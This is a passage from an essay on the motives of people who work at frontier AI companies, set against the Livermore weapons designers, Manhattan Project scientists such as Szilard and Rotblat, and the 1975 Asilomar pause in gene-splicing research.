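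The culture may be weakening as the company grows. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026, in *Fortune*) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to preserve its concern for safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision. Its share prospectus had warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what anyone feels.

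Ivan Vendrov, a junior employee at Anthropic in late 2022 and early 2023, has described arguing himself out of his doubts. He thought the company was spending too much effort on commercial products and doubted that its approach to safety would work for stronger models. "My gut says we're not doing what matters," he recalls thinking, as quoted in NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*. But he found his colleagues so persuasive that he blamed himself for losing the arguments and resolved to find better evidence. He eventually left before any of his shares vested, and says he hadn't even thought about them.

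In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) warns that he is reconstructing conversations from memory and that emotional moments are easier to remember. His story also leaves open whether intelligent colleagues argued him out of a sound instinct or a mistaken one.

Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley culture, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she had held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier AI companies, some of them her friends. Most had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old about the future. When she asked whether building the technology felt dissonant, the more common answer was that AI could end disease and make everyone richer if it went well, so the risk was worth taking. Others said that somebody would build it anyway, so they might as well try to make it safer and get a share of the money.

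Sun met a few influential people who did not mind whether humans stayed in charge, though she stresses that this view is unusual. She did not say how many researchers she had spoken to. The researchers' answers closely match the shared belief in AI's power and the replacement argument, but people who adopted either reason after taking the job would give the same answers as those who already held it.

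A more formal study suggests that the workplace influences how openly researchers discuss the automation of AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. All those at frontier companies said that they regularly discussed the possibility at work, and some said that their leaders encouraged them to. Academics described the opposite pressure, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

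These answers suggest that at least some people at the companies do think about the danger, though people can get used to something by talking about it every day. Interviewees at the companies also mentioned that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for frontier companies, which may partly explain the contrast. Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random, and they asked about risks and policy, not about why people do the work.

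### The weapons designers of Livermore

Nobody appears to have published long-term fieldwork from inside a frontier AI company. The best substitute may be a study of people who designed nuclear weapons. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against such weapons, moved to Livermore, California, in the late 1980s to study the staff of its weapons laboratory. He couldn't watch them work because he had no security clearance, so he lived among them, went to their churches and interviewed them at length.

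In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Gusterson describes a politically mixed group that included many liberals and churchgoers. They shared what he calls a central axiom, that the laboratory designed nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them. Some thought their work more ethical than designing conventional weapons, because armies do use those. New recruits were often unsure what they thought, but they became more confident as they gained clearances, learned to keep secrets and took part in nuclear tests. Each test that went as predicted strengthened their feeling that people could control the technology.

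Some psychologists at the time thought that weapons designers must be in denial. Gusterson argued instead that the designers had learned to feel safe around nuclear weapons, much as his fellow campaigners had learned to feel afraid of them. If he was right, a calm voice is poor evidence that the speaker doesn't feel a belief, and Soares and Yudkowsky may be reading too much into Amodei's smile. Learned confidence can still be misplaced, since tests that showed the bombs worked didn't show that deterrence would work.

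Anthropic's essays, interviews and company meetings could build confidence in a similar way. Its belief that a careful company has to lead the race also resembles the Livermore axiom, since both justify building something dangerous as a way to prevent disaster. But the weapons designers hoped their weapons would never be used, while AI companies sell their products to as many customers as possible.

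### Szilard and Rotblat

The Livermore designers joined an arms race already under way, but Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, helped to start the one before it. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and early in 1939 he asked colleagues abroad to keep their results on it secret. A French team published anyway. That summer he helped to draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was possible and hinted that Germany might be working on one. Szilard urged his own side to move quickly only after he had failed to get everyone to hold back, whereas Altman, in his 2015 email, went straight to urging speed.

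By 1945 Germany was beaten and Szilard had turned against using the bomb. In July he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to drop it on Japan unless Japan had refused detailed surrender terms. The scientists had built the weapon, but the government decided how to use it, and the petition did not reach Truman before the bombing.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He left that December, soon after learning that Germany had abandoned its attempt. Writers often call him the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, he explained why he thought the others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, which they wanted to settle before debating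 how to use the result. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers.

This case was an unusually clear test of the replacement argument, because the feared rival dropped out and almost everyone carried on. It is some of the best historical evidence that people can join a dangerous project for one reason and stay for others. It doesn't prove self-deception, because the war with Japan was a genuine new reason to continue, and secrecy kept many of the staff from knowing how little Germany had achieved. Rotblat's account of his colleagues' motives also came four decades later.

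Germany gave up on building a bomb at industrial scale in 1942, so the Manhattan Project spent most of its time racing a rival that had stopped. AI companies are less likely to make that mistake, since their competitors keep releasing models. For the same reason, a worried AI developer may never get the kind of news that freed Rotblat to leave the project.

The physicists did consider one way their work might kill everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and calculations by Hans Bethe and others showed that it could not. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, would have stopped work if the chance had been above about three in a million. Bethe later said that she had misunderstood Compton. If the figure is right, Amodei's lowest estimate is more than 30,000 times the risk Compton would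 have accepted. However, no one has a calculation for superintelligence comparable to the one Compton could rely on.

### The pause at Asilomar

Biologists offer the main example of researchers who stopped. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria, after a colleague objected that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Three years later, he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to halt two kinds of gene-splicing experiment until they knew more about the risks. By most accounts everyone complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for potentially more dangerous experiments and a ban on a few. In 1976 the US government turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed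 the rules as the years passed without an accident.

The biologists behaved as epistemic humility predicts, but they also had their own interests in mind. Many feared that politicians would impose harsher rules, and lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be liable for accidents.

| | Who controlled the work | Who stood to profit | Who believed in the danger | What worried researchers did |
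|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The US government, in secret | Few people; DuPont built the plutonium works for a fee of $1 | The scientists, who feared a German bomb most | Rotblat left, dozens signed a petition, nearly all kept working |
| Livermore, 1980s | The US government | Staff earned salaries and had no stake in sales | Mostly campaigners outside; staff thought the weapons prevented war | Came to trust deterrence |
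| Asilomar | The researchers and the agencies that funded them | Hardly anyone yet | The researchers, who were unsure how large it was | Paused for about seven months |
| Frontier AI | Private companies | Founders, staff and investors | Many of the builders and many outside experts | Some resigned; companies paused some work for days or weeks |

Because the state controlled the bomb, Szilard could not influence how his country used it, whereas Amodei and Altman can still decide what their companies train and release. But state control also meant that one government could have stopped the Manhattan Project with an order, and no single AI company can stop its rivals.

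The clearest difference between AI and the other cases is profit. The biologists paused a narrow kind of research for several months, and Genentech, the first company founded to sell gene-splicing products, did not open until 1976. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that a similar agreement would be harder to reach on newer controversies, partly because so many scientists now work for private companies.

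AI researchers have tried to follow this example. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought them to Asilomar to agree on principles for AI. Musk and Hassabis were among those who endorsed the principles, which include a promise that teams will cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Unlike Berg's 1974 letter, the principles did not name any experiments to stop.
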